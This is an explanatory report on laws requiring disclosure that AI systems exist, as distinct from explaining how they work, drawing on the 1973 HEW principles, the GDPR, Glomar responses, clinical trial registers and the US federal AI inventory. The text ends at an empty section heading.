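# Disclosing that an AI system exists, separately from disclosing how it works

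## What it means to disclose only that a system exists

An existence disclosure states that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, a training run or a computing cluster exists, or that an incident occurred, with at most enough detail to identify it. It contains much less information than an explanatory disclosure, which describes how a system works, including its data, design, test results and safeguards. Governments have begun to require existence disclosures in several forms, including lists of the AI systems that public agencies use and notices about models that a company runs but has not released.

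Suppose a benefits agency discloses only that it uses a software tool to score claims for the risk of fraud. It does not name the tool or its supplier, and it does not publish the error rate or list the data used to produce a score. A claimant cannot learn from this whether the tool scored her claim or, if it did, whether the score was fair. But she now knows that the tool exists and can ask the agency about it.

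Public authorities often argue that people who know how a fraud model works could learn to evade it, as *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a chapter of a training course on European AI and data protection law, points out. This gives agencies some reason to withhold the model's design, but a much weaker reason to withhold its existence, since claimants can hardly tailor their answers to a model when all they know is that the agency has one.

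For the fraud tool, the steps from bare existence to full explanation look roughly like this:

| Step | What the agency would state |
|---|---|
| Existence | It uses a tool that scores claims for fraud risk |
| Identity | The tool's name, version and supplier, and the office that runs it |
| Purpose | Which benefits and claimants it covers, and what follows from a high score |
| Performance | How often it flags honest claimants, and whether that differs between groups |
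| Inner workings | The input data, the training data, the design and the safeguards |

Existence disclosure goes no further than identifying the system. Purpose is a borderline case, because an agency may have no better label for a system than a short statement of its purpose, such as "fraud scoring". A label like that still counts as identification. Describing how the system performs or how it works inside is explanatory disclosure, which can be very long. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, developers of general-purpose models must give the firms that build on them the architecture, the number of parameters, and the type and provenance of the training data, among much else.

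The OECD's *Transparency and explainability*, a commentary on one of its AI principles, describes transparency as first disclosing when AI is in use, and then enabling people to understand how developers build, train and run it. The law professor Charlotte Tschider (2021) argued in *Beyond the "Black Box"* that telling people about automated decisions may be fairly straightforward, while explaining those decisions may be impractical or even impossible. Companies guard their algorithms as trade secrets, engineers may not fully understand what they have built, and an explanation can become wrong as a system continues to learn.

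### Four choices in every duty to disclose

Anyone who drafts a duty of this kind has to settle a trigger, a reporting unit, a recipient and a timing.

The trigger is the event or threshold that creates the duty to disclose. For the benefits agency, it could be buying the tool, testing it, or first using it on a real claim. If the drafters choose first use on a real claim, every pilot before that stays off the list. For a company that builds large models, the trigger may be a quantity, most often training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) used to train a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable, and US state law sets the threshold at more than 10^26 training operations. A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about three years to perform that many. Public release is another natural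 trigger, but it misses internal deployment, which is the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not the company ever releases it.

The reporting unit is what counts as one entry, such as a use case, a model, a developer, a cluster, or an incident. If three offices each use the same fraud model for four benefits, the agency has one entry when the unit is the model and twelve when the unit is the use case. Two honest agencies with identical software could therefore publish lists of very different lengths if they use different units. The unit is also needed to calculate coverage, which is the share of the things under the duty that appear in the declarations.

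The recipient of the disclosure may be the person a decision affects, a government body, or everyone. A public register is a list of declared systems that anyone can read, while a confidential filing goes only to a government body. The timing of the disclosure determines what the recipient can still do. Notice before first use gives the recipient time to object, but a yearly list can miss a system that is introduced and withdrawn between lists.

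### The 1973 principle and the GDPR

The idea that a system's existence needs its own disclosure rule is older than most AI technology. In the early 1970s the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) set up a committee on computerised personal records under Willis Ware of the Rand Corporation. Many of its members, probably most, saw no urgency at first, but the committee gradually concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973), proposed a code of fair information practice with five principles. The first was that there must be no personal-data system "whose very existence is secret". The others let people see their records, correct them and block new uses of them, and made record keepers responsible for the data's reliability.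 People can't make much use of those rights if they don't know the system exists.

The committee also wrote a notice rule that settles all four choices. Maintaining an automated personal-data system triggers the duty, and the organisation must notify the public about each system once a year. An organisation with several systems must publish all its notices at the same time, presumably so that readers can see them together. Anyone planning to create or enlarge a system must give notice early enough for the people it may affect to comment. The committee wanted the rule enforced with civil and criminal penalties.

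The notice was to cover the "existence and character" of each system under nine headings, including the number of people on file, the sources of the data, every type of use and the name of the person responsible. So the rule that was meant to carry out a principle about existence alone also required much disclosure about purpose and design. A drafter who starts from "say that it exists" will be tempted to require more in the same way.

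Article 13(2)(f) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, lists the existence of a system and an explanation of it as separate disclosures. An organisation that collects personal data from someone must disclose to that person, at the time of collection, "the existence of automated decision-making, including profiling", and, "at least in those cases, meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences for the person. The clause mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 13 does not require the organisation to send the disclosure to a regulator or add the system to a list, so a thousand claimants could each know about a fraud tool while nobody knows how many such tools the country has.

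An organisation may have to disclose that an automated system exists even when the reason for requiring an explanation of it does not apply. BDK Advokati's *Austrian authorities interpret GDPR access right*, a law firm's summary, describes an Austrian case on the parallel wording in the GDPR's right of access. The data protection authority had held that an organisation owed a full account of its automated decisions, including their logic, because those decisions had legal or similarly significant effects. The court found no evidence of such effects but still required the organisation to disclose the existence of any automated decision-making or profiling.

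The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises a ruling by the EU's highest court on what counts as "meaningful information about the logic". A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet that standard, but showing how different data would have changed the result might. A company that claims trade secrets must give the material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling eases Tschider's worry somewhat, since a useful explanation need not reproduce the whole mechanism, but somebody still has to work out and write that explanation.

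Disclosing that a system exists is easier than explaining how it works, but people can still dispute what triggers the duty to disclose. In an earlier case about the German credit agency Schufa, the same court had to decide whether a credit score is itself an automated decision or only something a bank consults before making one. According to *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, the court held that a score can count as the decision when a third party draws strongly on it. Britain's amended Article 13, *Information to be provided where personal data are collected*, still lists existence and logic separately. The EU text may change. In *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, White reported in October 2026 that member states had agreed their position for negotiations on amending the GDPR.

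### Deep and shallow secrets

The best account of why it matters just to know that something exists comes from writing about state secrecy. A secret is deep when outsiders do not suspect that there is anything to know, and shallow when they know that someone is withholding something but not what it is. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen applied this distinction at length to government. He credits it to the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who introduced it in 1988 for dealings between private parties. An employee who knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance faces a shallow secret, and she can press for an answer or decide not to bother. If she does not suspect that there was a meeting, she cannot make that choice. Disclosing only that an AI system exists turns a deep secret into a shallow one, because people learn that there is a system to ask about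 but not how it works.

Much transparency law doesn't help with deep secrets, because it depends on someone making a request. The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets people ask federal agencies for records, but they must describe the records they want, and they can't describe the test results of a fraud tool they have never heard of. Lawsuits have the same problem. Pozen adds that request-based laws may push officials towards deeper secrecy to avoid requests.

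Pozen prefers duties to disclose that a type of act has occurred, without necessarily disclosing its content. An ambitious version would copy Sweden, where departments list their documents in an official register. A department could still refuse to release a particular document, but outsiders would have a sense of what it was doing. Pozen acknowledges that an official may ignore the duty and never get caught, although doing so breaks the law, which makes secrecy riskier. He also acknowledges that legislators cannot foresee everything that will matter, and that if they respond by demanding a great deal of detail, they overwhelm both the agencies and themselves with paperwork.

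Pozen treats the depth of a secret as a matter of degree, which depends on how many people know of the secret, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they learn it. His running example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. Telling a few Justice Department lawyers that some such plot is under way may be enough to stop it, because their job is to enforce the law and they do not share the CIA's habits. Telling the entire public the day after the killing would be too late to stop it. An early confidential filing with the right office can therefore do more than a public register that comes out late.

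A harder problem is that whether a secret counts as deep depends on how generally it is described. During the Second World War, everybody assumed that the US government was developing new weapons, but hardly anyone outside guessed at a nuclear one. The atomic bomb was therefore a deep secret if described as "a nuclear weapons programme", but not if described as "a weapons programme". Pozen has no general solution, and the same difficulty arises in choosing the reporting unit. "This agency uses AI" is a true statement of existence, but it surprises nobody and leaves the fraud tool about as well hidden as before.

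### When existence is the sensitive part

Pozen finds deep secrets much harder to justify than shallow ones, but he allows that some may be benign. Sometimes the mere fact that something exists reveals what its keeper has good reason to protect. The standard reply from US agencies in such cases is that they can neither confirm nor deny that the requested records exist. OGIS's *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide from the federal office that helps resolve FOIA disputes, describes the reply's origin. In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific. The CIA had a ship built to raise it, the Hughes Glomar Explorer, under the cover story that the billionaire Howard Hughes was going to mine the ocean floor. The press learned the real story in early 1975, after a burglary at Hughes's office. A journalist, Harriet Phillippi, then asked the CIA for its records of attempts to persuade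 the media not to publish, and the CIA gave this reply. Such replies are now called Glomar responses, after the ship.

Phillippi sued. In *Harriet Ann Phillippi, Appellant, v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), the federal appeals court in Washington compared her to someone who asks for a document reading either "yes, we have records" or "no, we do not" and is refused. This comparison treats the existence of records as information in its own right, which an agency may have grounds to withhold. However, the court did not uphold the CIA's refusal. Phillippi had not argued that the government could never answer this way, so the judges ruled only on how it must defend such an answer. It must first give a public explanation, as detailed as possible, which the requester can test. Only then, if necessary, may it give secret evidence to the judge alone. The court sent the case back, and the new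 Carter administration gave up the CIA's position. According to the 1981 sequel, *Phillippi v. CIA*, the government acknowledged the agency's role in May 1977.

Merely confirming that something exists can do damage when the question is so narrow that the answer reveals the content. The national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, argued in an affidavit that officially naming the agencies involved would disclose the nature and purpose of the programme. Once people know that the CIA is behind a mining ship, they can guess that it is not there to mine. In privacy cases, if someone asks for the criminal investigation file on a named neighbour, confirming that the file exists already does the harm. OGIS therefore advises requesters to try a broader question. The same would hold for AI. Confirming that the tax office scores returns with a model would reveal little, but confirming that it has a model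 for tracing a particular family's trusts would tip off the family.

A Glomar reply, which neither confirms nor denies that records exist, fails once the agency has officially acknowledged them. Leaks and press reports do not count as acknowledgement. In 2013 an appeals court rejected the CIA's refusal to confirm or deny that it had documents on drone strikes, because the agency had itself acknowledged having them. EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Rejects "Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Defense for Government Secrecy* (2013) contrasts that ruling with an earlier case that EPIC, a privacy group, lost against the National Security Agency, where widespread news coverage had not amounted to acknowledgement. Even after a requester defeats a Glomar reply, the agency checks the records against FOIA's nine exemptions and may withhold every page.

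## What an overseer can do with a bare list

A list that gives only the names of AI systems is still useful to an overseer, meaning a regulator, legislator, journalist or anyone else who checks on the systems. She is in much the same position as a requester who has just defeated a Glomar reply, a refusal to confirm or deny that records exist. She knows whom to ask for more, has a total against which to count missing reports, and can draw conclusions when the owner of a listed system stays silent. Most of the measured evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have had to list many of their clinical trials since the mid-2000s.

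### Knowing whom to ask

A regulator cannot use its power to demand documents about an AI system if it does not know the system exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes this problem as circular. A regulator normally establishes that a company falls under the law, then compels it to hand over information, and then assesses whether it complies. But whether an AI company falls under the law depends on facts such as how much training compute it used, and the regulator cannot compel the company to reveal those facts until it has established that the law applies. When a company sells a model, the regulator can rely on outside evidence, because customers, researchers, reporters and competitors can see the product. A model deployed only internally produces no such evidence.

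Their clearest example is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill introduced in September 2025 by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of these systems would have to take part and give the Secretary of Energy, "on request", materials that could include the code, the training data and the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Nobody could release such a system without complying. A year later the bill had not come to a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in mid-September that the two senators were pressing the leadership for a vote, while the Speaker of the House had signalled that the House would not act on AI before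 a recess lasting until after the November election.

On paper, the bill requires about as much explanatory disclosure as a government could want. The duty starts very early, because someone counts as a developer once they have taken "steps to initiate a training run". But no clause requires a developer to notify the department that it has a system above the threshold, or is about to train one. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could breach the duty to participate by operating a highly capable internal system for years, and go undetected unless an employee came forward or the company released the system.

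They also write that the bill has no enforcement mechanism for systems that stay inside the company, because the ban on deployment applies only to systems that leave the developer's custody. This is not quite right. The bill sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for breaching either the ban or the duty to participate, and that duty does not depend on release. A company with a secret internal model would therefore owe the fine if anyone found out, but the bill provides no way to detect such a model.

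The Secretary might be able to escape this circle by asking developers directly. Very few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations, and officials know most of their names. The bill lets the Secretary request any information "necessary to carry out the program", so he could presumably ask each company for a list of all its systems above the threshold. That would probably work for the famous laboratories, but he would have to keep asking, and he would miss any developer he had not thought of. Such a list is itself an existence disclosure, and a standing duty to send a short notice when a training run begins would get him the same information without his having to guess whom to ask or when. New York partly does this by requiring large developers to register, which gives officials the companies' names but not the names of their internal models.

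### Counting what is missing

Suppose a law requires a safety report on every fraud model that a public agency uses, and the regulator has received 80 reports. Without a list of the models, she cannot tell whether she has all the reports or only 80 out of 400. The list would let her name every agency that has not reported.

Medicine needed such a list because people who run clinical trials sometimes choose not to publish disappointing results. If they publish only the successes, doctors think treatments work better than they do. The US government opened a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. Many researchers did not use it until the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the editors of leading journals, required it. From July 2005, its member journals would consider a new trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first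 patient. Deborah Zarin and colleagues, who ran the register, counted 13,153 registrations in May 2005 and 22,714 that October.

The editors' rule had no legal force, and researchers could take an unregistered trial to a less strict journal. *Registration of published randomized trials*, a review that pooled 19 studies covering 5,144 trials, estimated that the registered share of published randomised trials rose from 25% in 2005 to 52% in 2015. Some of those trials had begun before the rule, but researchers had registered only 66% of 938 trials that started enrolling after 2005.

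Congress added a legal duty in 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. For many kinds of drug and device trial, the sponsor (the company, university or agency responsible) must register the trial and must post the results within a year of its primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the main outcome. The rule that settled exactly which trials the law covers took effect only in 2017.

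DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, then used the register to check on every sponsor at once. They downloaded the entire database, which held 316,342 trials in September 2019, and wrote code to pick out the 4,209 that the law covered and whose deadline had passed without an official extension. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 1,722 of these (41%) and at some point for 2,686 (64%), leaving 1,523 with no results. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31% on time. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day for each trial, and the researchers estimated that strict enforcement could have raised over $4 billion, but they could not find any fines that had been imposed.

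They could not have done this with a bare list of trial names, because the code needed each trial's completion date and the entries that determine whether the law covers it. Two earlier audits, from 2012 and 2015, wrongly included some trials because the register did not yet hold those entries. An AI register meant to supply the total against which compliance is measured would also have to record whatever facts trigger the later duty, such as the date of first use. This requires only slightly more than identifying the system, but a drafter could easily forget to include it.

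By two newer counts, the share of covered trials with results has risen since 2019, but between a fifth and a third still have none. DeVito and colleagues set up a website that updates their audit every day. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (Malički, Nachev and colleagues, 2025) cites its figures for April 2025, when 20,039 of 25,691 trials (78%) had results. The count from the US Food and Drug Administration, which enforces the law, is less favourable. In its internal analysis, 29.6% of the studies that the law very probably covers had no results on the register (FDA, 2026). The two counts presumably classify trials differently.

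The register has also made it easy to find the people responsible. On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. It could hardly have addressed them without a list. Sanctions have not followed as easily. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of academic centres, reports that the maximum fine had risen to $14,724 per study per day by late 2025. The latest formal step was a pair of noncompliance letters to the companies Duchesnay and Addex, reported in November by Russo (2026) in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*.

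The FDA has a partial defence. In *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*, Califf, Cutler and colleagues (2025) present the agency's view that its notices have been very effective with the sponsors who receive them. They add that the FDA must gather evidence that the law covers a trial before it can enforce anything, and that fewer than 15% of the registered studies begun between January 2017 and January 2023 appear to be covered. Malički and colleagues examined 1,091 trials with links to seven California universities, all completed between 2014 and 2017. The law required results for only 92 of them, and only two of those had overdue results that one of the universities was responsible for reporting. By that measure the universities did very well. But almost a fifth of the 1,091 trials had no results in any form five years after completion, and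 an overseer who counted only breaches of the law would miss nearly all of these.

A total can also mislead if the list it comes from is incomplete. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) checked the register against an independent source. When the FDA approves a drug, it publishes reviews that describe the trials the company submitted. The reviews for 30 new heart and diabetes drugs approved between 2005 and 2014 covered 183 trials that tested whether the drugs worked. Of the 105 trials completed before the 2007 Act took effect, 73 (70%) were on the register. These included 63 of the 80 trials that the FDA's reviewers judged positive, but only 10 of the 25 that they judged negative or equivocal. Someone who took the register as complete would have missed about a fifth of the positive trials and more than half of the others.

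All 78 trials completed after the Act took effect were on the register. This is encouraging for mandatory listing, but the sample is favourable. The FDA's reviews cover only approved drugs, so trials of failed drugs are absent, and only seven of the later trials were negative or equivocal. A company seeking approval also has to show its trials to the FDA anyway, so it has little to gain by hiding them from the register, unlike the developer of an internal AI model.

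### When silence becomes informative

A list can also put pressure on people who have no duty to explain anything. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* set out the basic argument in 1981. Suppose many suppliers sell fraud-scoring tools, and each has a verified test score between 0 and 1. If they all keep quiet, buyers assume that each tool is average, at 0.5, so every supplier above 0.5 does better by publishing its score. Once those suppliers have published, buyers know that the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5, and assume 0.25. Now a supplier with 0.4 wants to publish too. This continues until only the very worst suppliers have nothing to gain by publishing, and buyers can treat silence as a sign of a very low score.

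This depends on strong assumptions. The evidence must be verifiable, or a supplier with a score of 0.2 would claim 0.9. Buyers must notice the silence and be suspicious of it. Disclosure must also be free. If publishing costs a supplier some amount c, measured on the same scale as quality, then every supplier with a score below 2c stays silent, so a cost of 0.1 is enough to silence the bottom fifth. Finally, buyers must know that the tool exists, because they cannot mark down a supplier for silence about a deep secret. Disclosing that the tool exists meets only this last condition.

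Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that everyone has evidence. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which is about company managers and investors. If investors are unsure whether a manager has any information, a manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news.

A simple version of his model shows how much this matters. Let quality be uniform between 0 and 1, so that every value is equally likely, and let p be the probability that the holder of a system has evidence of its quality. A holder without evidence can't disclose anything. Call t the quality that outsiders assume when they meet silence. A holder whose evidence shows more than t will disclose it, and one whose evidence shows less will not. The silent group is then a mixture. A share 1 − p of all holders have no evidence, and their average quality is 1/2. A further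 share p × t have evidence and hide it, and their average is t/2. If outsiders guess correctly, t must equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

t = [(1 − p)/2 + p t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p t]

Multiplying out gives p t² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

The same algebra gives the share of holders who stay silent, which is √(1 − p), and the share of the silent who are hiding something, which is 1 − √(1 − p).

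| Probability p that a holder has evidence | Quality t that outsiders assume from silence | Share of holders who stay silent | Share of the silent who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.49 | 95% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

When p is 0.5, a supplier that scores 0.05 can stay silent and be judged as if it had scored 0.41, which is not far below average. As p approaches 1, t falls to 0, which gives the result that Grossman and Milgrom found.

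This seriously limits what an existence disclosure can do for AI. If a benefits agency lists its fraud tool, claimants learn that the tool exists, but not whether anyone has tested it. An agency that withholds bad test results therefore looks the same as one that never ran a test. For silence to suggest bad results, a government would have to raise p, either by requiring a test or by requiring agencies to disclose that a test has taken place. The second option is still an existence disclosure, but of a test rather than a system.

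A trial register already works that way, because every entry is a test. Once the completion date has passed, outsiders can be fairly sure that the sponsor has some data, so p is close to 1 and they should suspect bad results if the sponsor stays silent. That suspicion would have been justified for the trials that Phillips and colleagues examined. Before the Act, 12 of the 105 trials were never published in a journal, and the FDA's reviewers had judged eight of those 12 negative or equivocal, compared with 17 (18%) of the 93 that were published. The numbers are small, and the difference came from the diabetes drugs, but a doctor who knew of an unpublished trial had good reason to be suspicious. She probably would not have known about the trial if the company had not registered it.

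The model is much worse at predicting what sponsors do. If silence about a finished trial were so damaging, nearly all sponsors would post their results without any threat of fines, but DeVito and colleagues' audit found 1,523 unreported trials. Few doctors probably look up overdue trials, and the median trial in the audit had only 57 participants. Paperwork also seems to be part of the explanation. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of reporting were about 17 times as high for sponsors with the most registered trials as for the smallest sponsors, which looks more like a difference in administrative capacity than in honesty. Deliberate concealment may account for some of the rest. Companies reported more often than universities and other non-industry sponsors, but their overdue trials were more likely to stay unreported.

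### Positive results before and after registration

A much-cited study suggests that registration may also change what researchers report. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded them since 1970, and each had direct costs above $500,000 a year. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only two (8%) did. All of the later trials had been registered on ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

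The study cannot show that registration made the positive results disappear. Registration coincides exactly with the period, so anything else that changed around 2000 would fit the data equally well. Kaplan and Irvin made no causal claim. They ruled out some alternatives; for instance, trials compared the treatment with a placebo about as often in both periods. But they acknowledged that ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and that the institute had become much more involved in designing the trials.

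Kaplan and Irvin checked whether researchers had registered a trial before publishing it, not before starting it. By the start years they list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. So many of the researchers may have registered when the work was well under way, a weaker constraint than the one the editors imposed in 2005.

Even if registration caused the drop, it probably didn't do so by disclosing that the trials existed. Kaplan and Irvin chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them, so few failures can have been missing from the earlier group. They suspect that registration matters because researchers must name a trial's main outcome in advance and can't later switch to whichever measure came out best. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so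 almost half might have reported a success if researchers had been free to choose. To prevent such switching, a register has to record what the researchers said they would measure, which is already a piece of explanatory disclosure.

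## The US federal inventory of AI uses

Since December 2020, US federal agencies have had to list their own uses of AI every year, mostly in public. The 2025 list has 3,611 entries. Unlike the trial register, this inventory is kept by a government about itself, and the office that writes the inventory's rules belongs to the same administration as most of the agencies that follow them.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces the inventory requirement to an executive order from near the end of Donald Trump's first term. The order told agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified and sensitive ones. Congress wrote the requirement into law in December 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency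 spending and management, issues detailed instructions. The Biden administration added questions about risk, and the second Trump administration kept the inventory but changed some of those questions.

### What counts as a use, and when agencies report it

Agencies report AI by use case, which OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines as "the specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to carry out an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. OMB does not say how finely to divide scenarios, so two agencies can count the same software differently.

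An agency should add an AI use to the inventory as soon as it starts developing or acquiring the AI, and keep it there through any pilot and full deployment. This applies even if a contractor built the AI or the AI is part of larger software. An agency that is unsure whether to list a use should include it.

Agencies had to send their 2025 inventories to OMB by 22 December 2025 and post the releasable part on their own websites, as a machine-readable file, by 28 January 2026. The original deadlines were in November and early December, but a 43-day government shutdown delayed them. OMB at first circulated its instructions for this public list only inside government, according to *Trump White House issues internal federal guidance on AI reporting*, an article from FedScoop, a trade news site that obtained a copy dated 27 June.

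An agency that uses no AI must email OMB and post a notice on its website that it currently uses none. If an agency's website has neither a list of AI uses nor this notice, a reader therefore knows that the agency has broken the rule, whether or not it uses AI.

### Two tiers, with extra questions for high-impact uses

OMB decided that it was impractical for agencies to describe every use of off-the-shelf AI individually, so it named 20 common categories that they may report collectively. These include transcribing meetings, writing first drafts, summarising long reports, generating code, sorting email and unlocking phones by face recognition. For each category, an agency only has to "certify the existence of such use cases" to OMB and the public. This discloses little more than existence, so a reader learns that somebody in the agency drafts documents with AI, but not who, with which product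 or about what. Some agencies volunteer more. The Department of Energy's inventory page, for example, links to a collective list with estimated licence counts.

Congress seems to have expected even less disclosure. The Act's definition of an AI system, which OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) quotes, excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, "such as a word processor or map navigation system". OMB's 20 categories include both AI tools in word processors and AI map applications.

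Each of the other covered uses has its own entry, with up to 23 fields. Some fields only identify the use, such as those for its name, the office responsible and the vendor. Others describe the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, the data used to train or test it, and the demographic variables it takes into account. The inventory, like the 1973 HEW notice rule, therefore covers much more than whether a system exists.

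A high-impact use always needs its own entry, even if it falls into one of the common categories. AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health, or access to government services. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, including detecting fraud in government services and screening job applicants. An agency official can overcome the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use does not meet the definition.

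Once an agency has fully deployed a high-impact use, it must answer nine more questions, on topics including testing before deployment, independent review, monitoring and appeals. Outside the inventory, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put a set of minimum safeguards in place for each high-impact use or stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt from the safeguards if the chief AI officer approves them. These requirements give an agency a practical reason to prefer that a use not be labeled high-impact.

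| Kind of use | What OMB receives | What the public can read |
|---|---|---|
| One of the 20 common categories | A certificate that the agency has such uses | The list of categories |
| Any other covered use | An entry with up to 23 fields | The entry, minus details the agency may withhold |
| Deployed high-impact use | The same, plus nine fields on risk management | The same, minus details the agency may withhold |
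| Use withheld from the public | The entry | Nothing, except a count if the agency has waived safeguards |

### Exclusions, withheld uses and waivers

The inventory omits some of the government's most consequential AI. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not have to file one, and other agencies leave out AI that forms part of a national security system. Basic and applied research is also exempt, unless the agency means to develop the AI into an application for its own use, the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or there is an approved agreement to move it into operations.

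Agencies may also report a use to OMB but keep it off the public list where existing law and government policy allow, including under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. If removing a few details would make a use publishable, the agency must publish the rest. OMB explicitly prohibits agencies from withholding a use because the public never interacts with it, or to hide inefficiency, lawbreaking or embarrassment.

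A chief AI officer may waive one or more of the safeguards for a high-impact use, on the ground that a safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary with its reasons. If the use is secret, the agency must still publish how many uses have at least one waiver and how many safeguards it has waived for each. A reader might learn, for example, that an agency has two undisclosed systems, one with two safeguards waived and the other with one. In Pozen's terms that is a shallow secret, and a member of Congress could press the agency for details. The waiver rule exempts only the intelligence agencies, so the Defense Department must report waivers even though it does not have to produce an inventory.

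But OMB requires no count of withheld uses that have no waiver, so an agency could leave such uses off its public list without telling readers that any exist. In GAO's first review of the inventories, published in December 2023, agencies had made 888 uses public and withheld 353 as sensitive or otherwise not for disclosure, Federal News Network reported. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Justice Department does acknowledge that its 2025 list is incomplete because of restrictions on sharing information. Adding the number of withheld uses to that acknowledgement would reveal very little about any particular system, and it would give overseers a total to work from.

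### Why the list grew by both 105% and 70%

OMB released a merged file of the 2025 inventories on 14 April 2026. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) lists 3,611 uses from 56 agencies, 445 of them high-impact. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had 215 of the high-impact uses. Agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), so about half of the entries were not in use. Some of these were still in preparation, and roughly 9% of all entries were retired.

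Both of those articles put the growth since 2024 at 105%. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, and so does Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think tank's review of three years of inventories. The sources agree on the 2025 total, but the 105% figure compares it with an incomplete total for 2024. On 17 December 2024, one day after that year's deadline, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. Four late agencies then added 376 uses: 240 from the Justice Department, 66 from Transportation, 54 from Education and 16 from the National Credit Union Administration. By 23 January 2025, the total on OMB's updated page was 2,133.

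The late entries included a disproportionate share of the uses that agencies had labelled as affecting rights or safety, the Biden administration's equivalent of high-impact. The Justice Department accounted for 124 of these 351 uses, so the December version left out more than a third of them.

Even 70% overstates the growth in actual use, mainly because of NASA. It reported 390 uses in the inventories GAO reviewed in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. Officials at NASA and the Energy Department told GAO that their numbers fell in 2024 because new instructions had clarified which research was exempt. When NASA's total rose again, a spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much, but that it was now listing research and development uses it had previously left out. Energy's total also rose, from 79 to 340, though it is less clear how much of that increase came from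 changes in reporting.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 list as of 17 December 2024 | 1,757 | 3,611 | 105% |
| 2024 list as of 23 January 2025 | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| The same, without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| The same, without NASA or Energy | 2,036 | 2,846 | 40% |

About 40% to 50% is probably a better estimate than either headline figure, although other agencies may have changed their habits too. When FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings review, whether the increase reflected better reporting or more AI, she answered, "It's probably both and also NASA."

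### What auditors found

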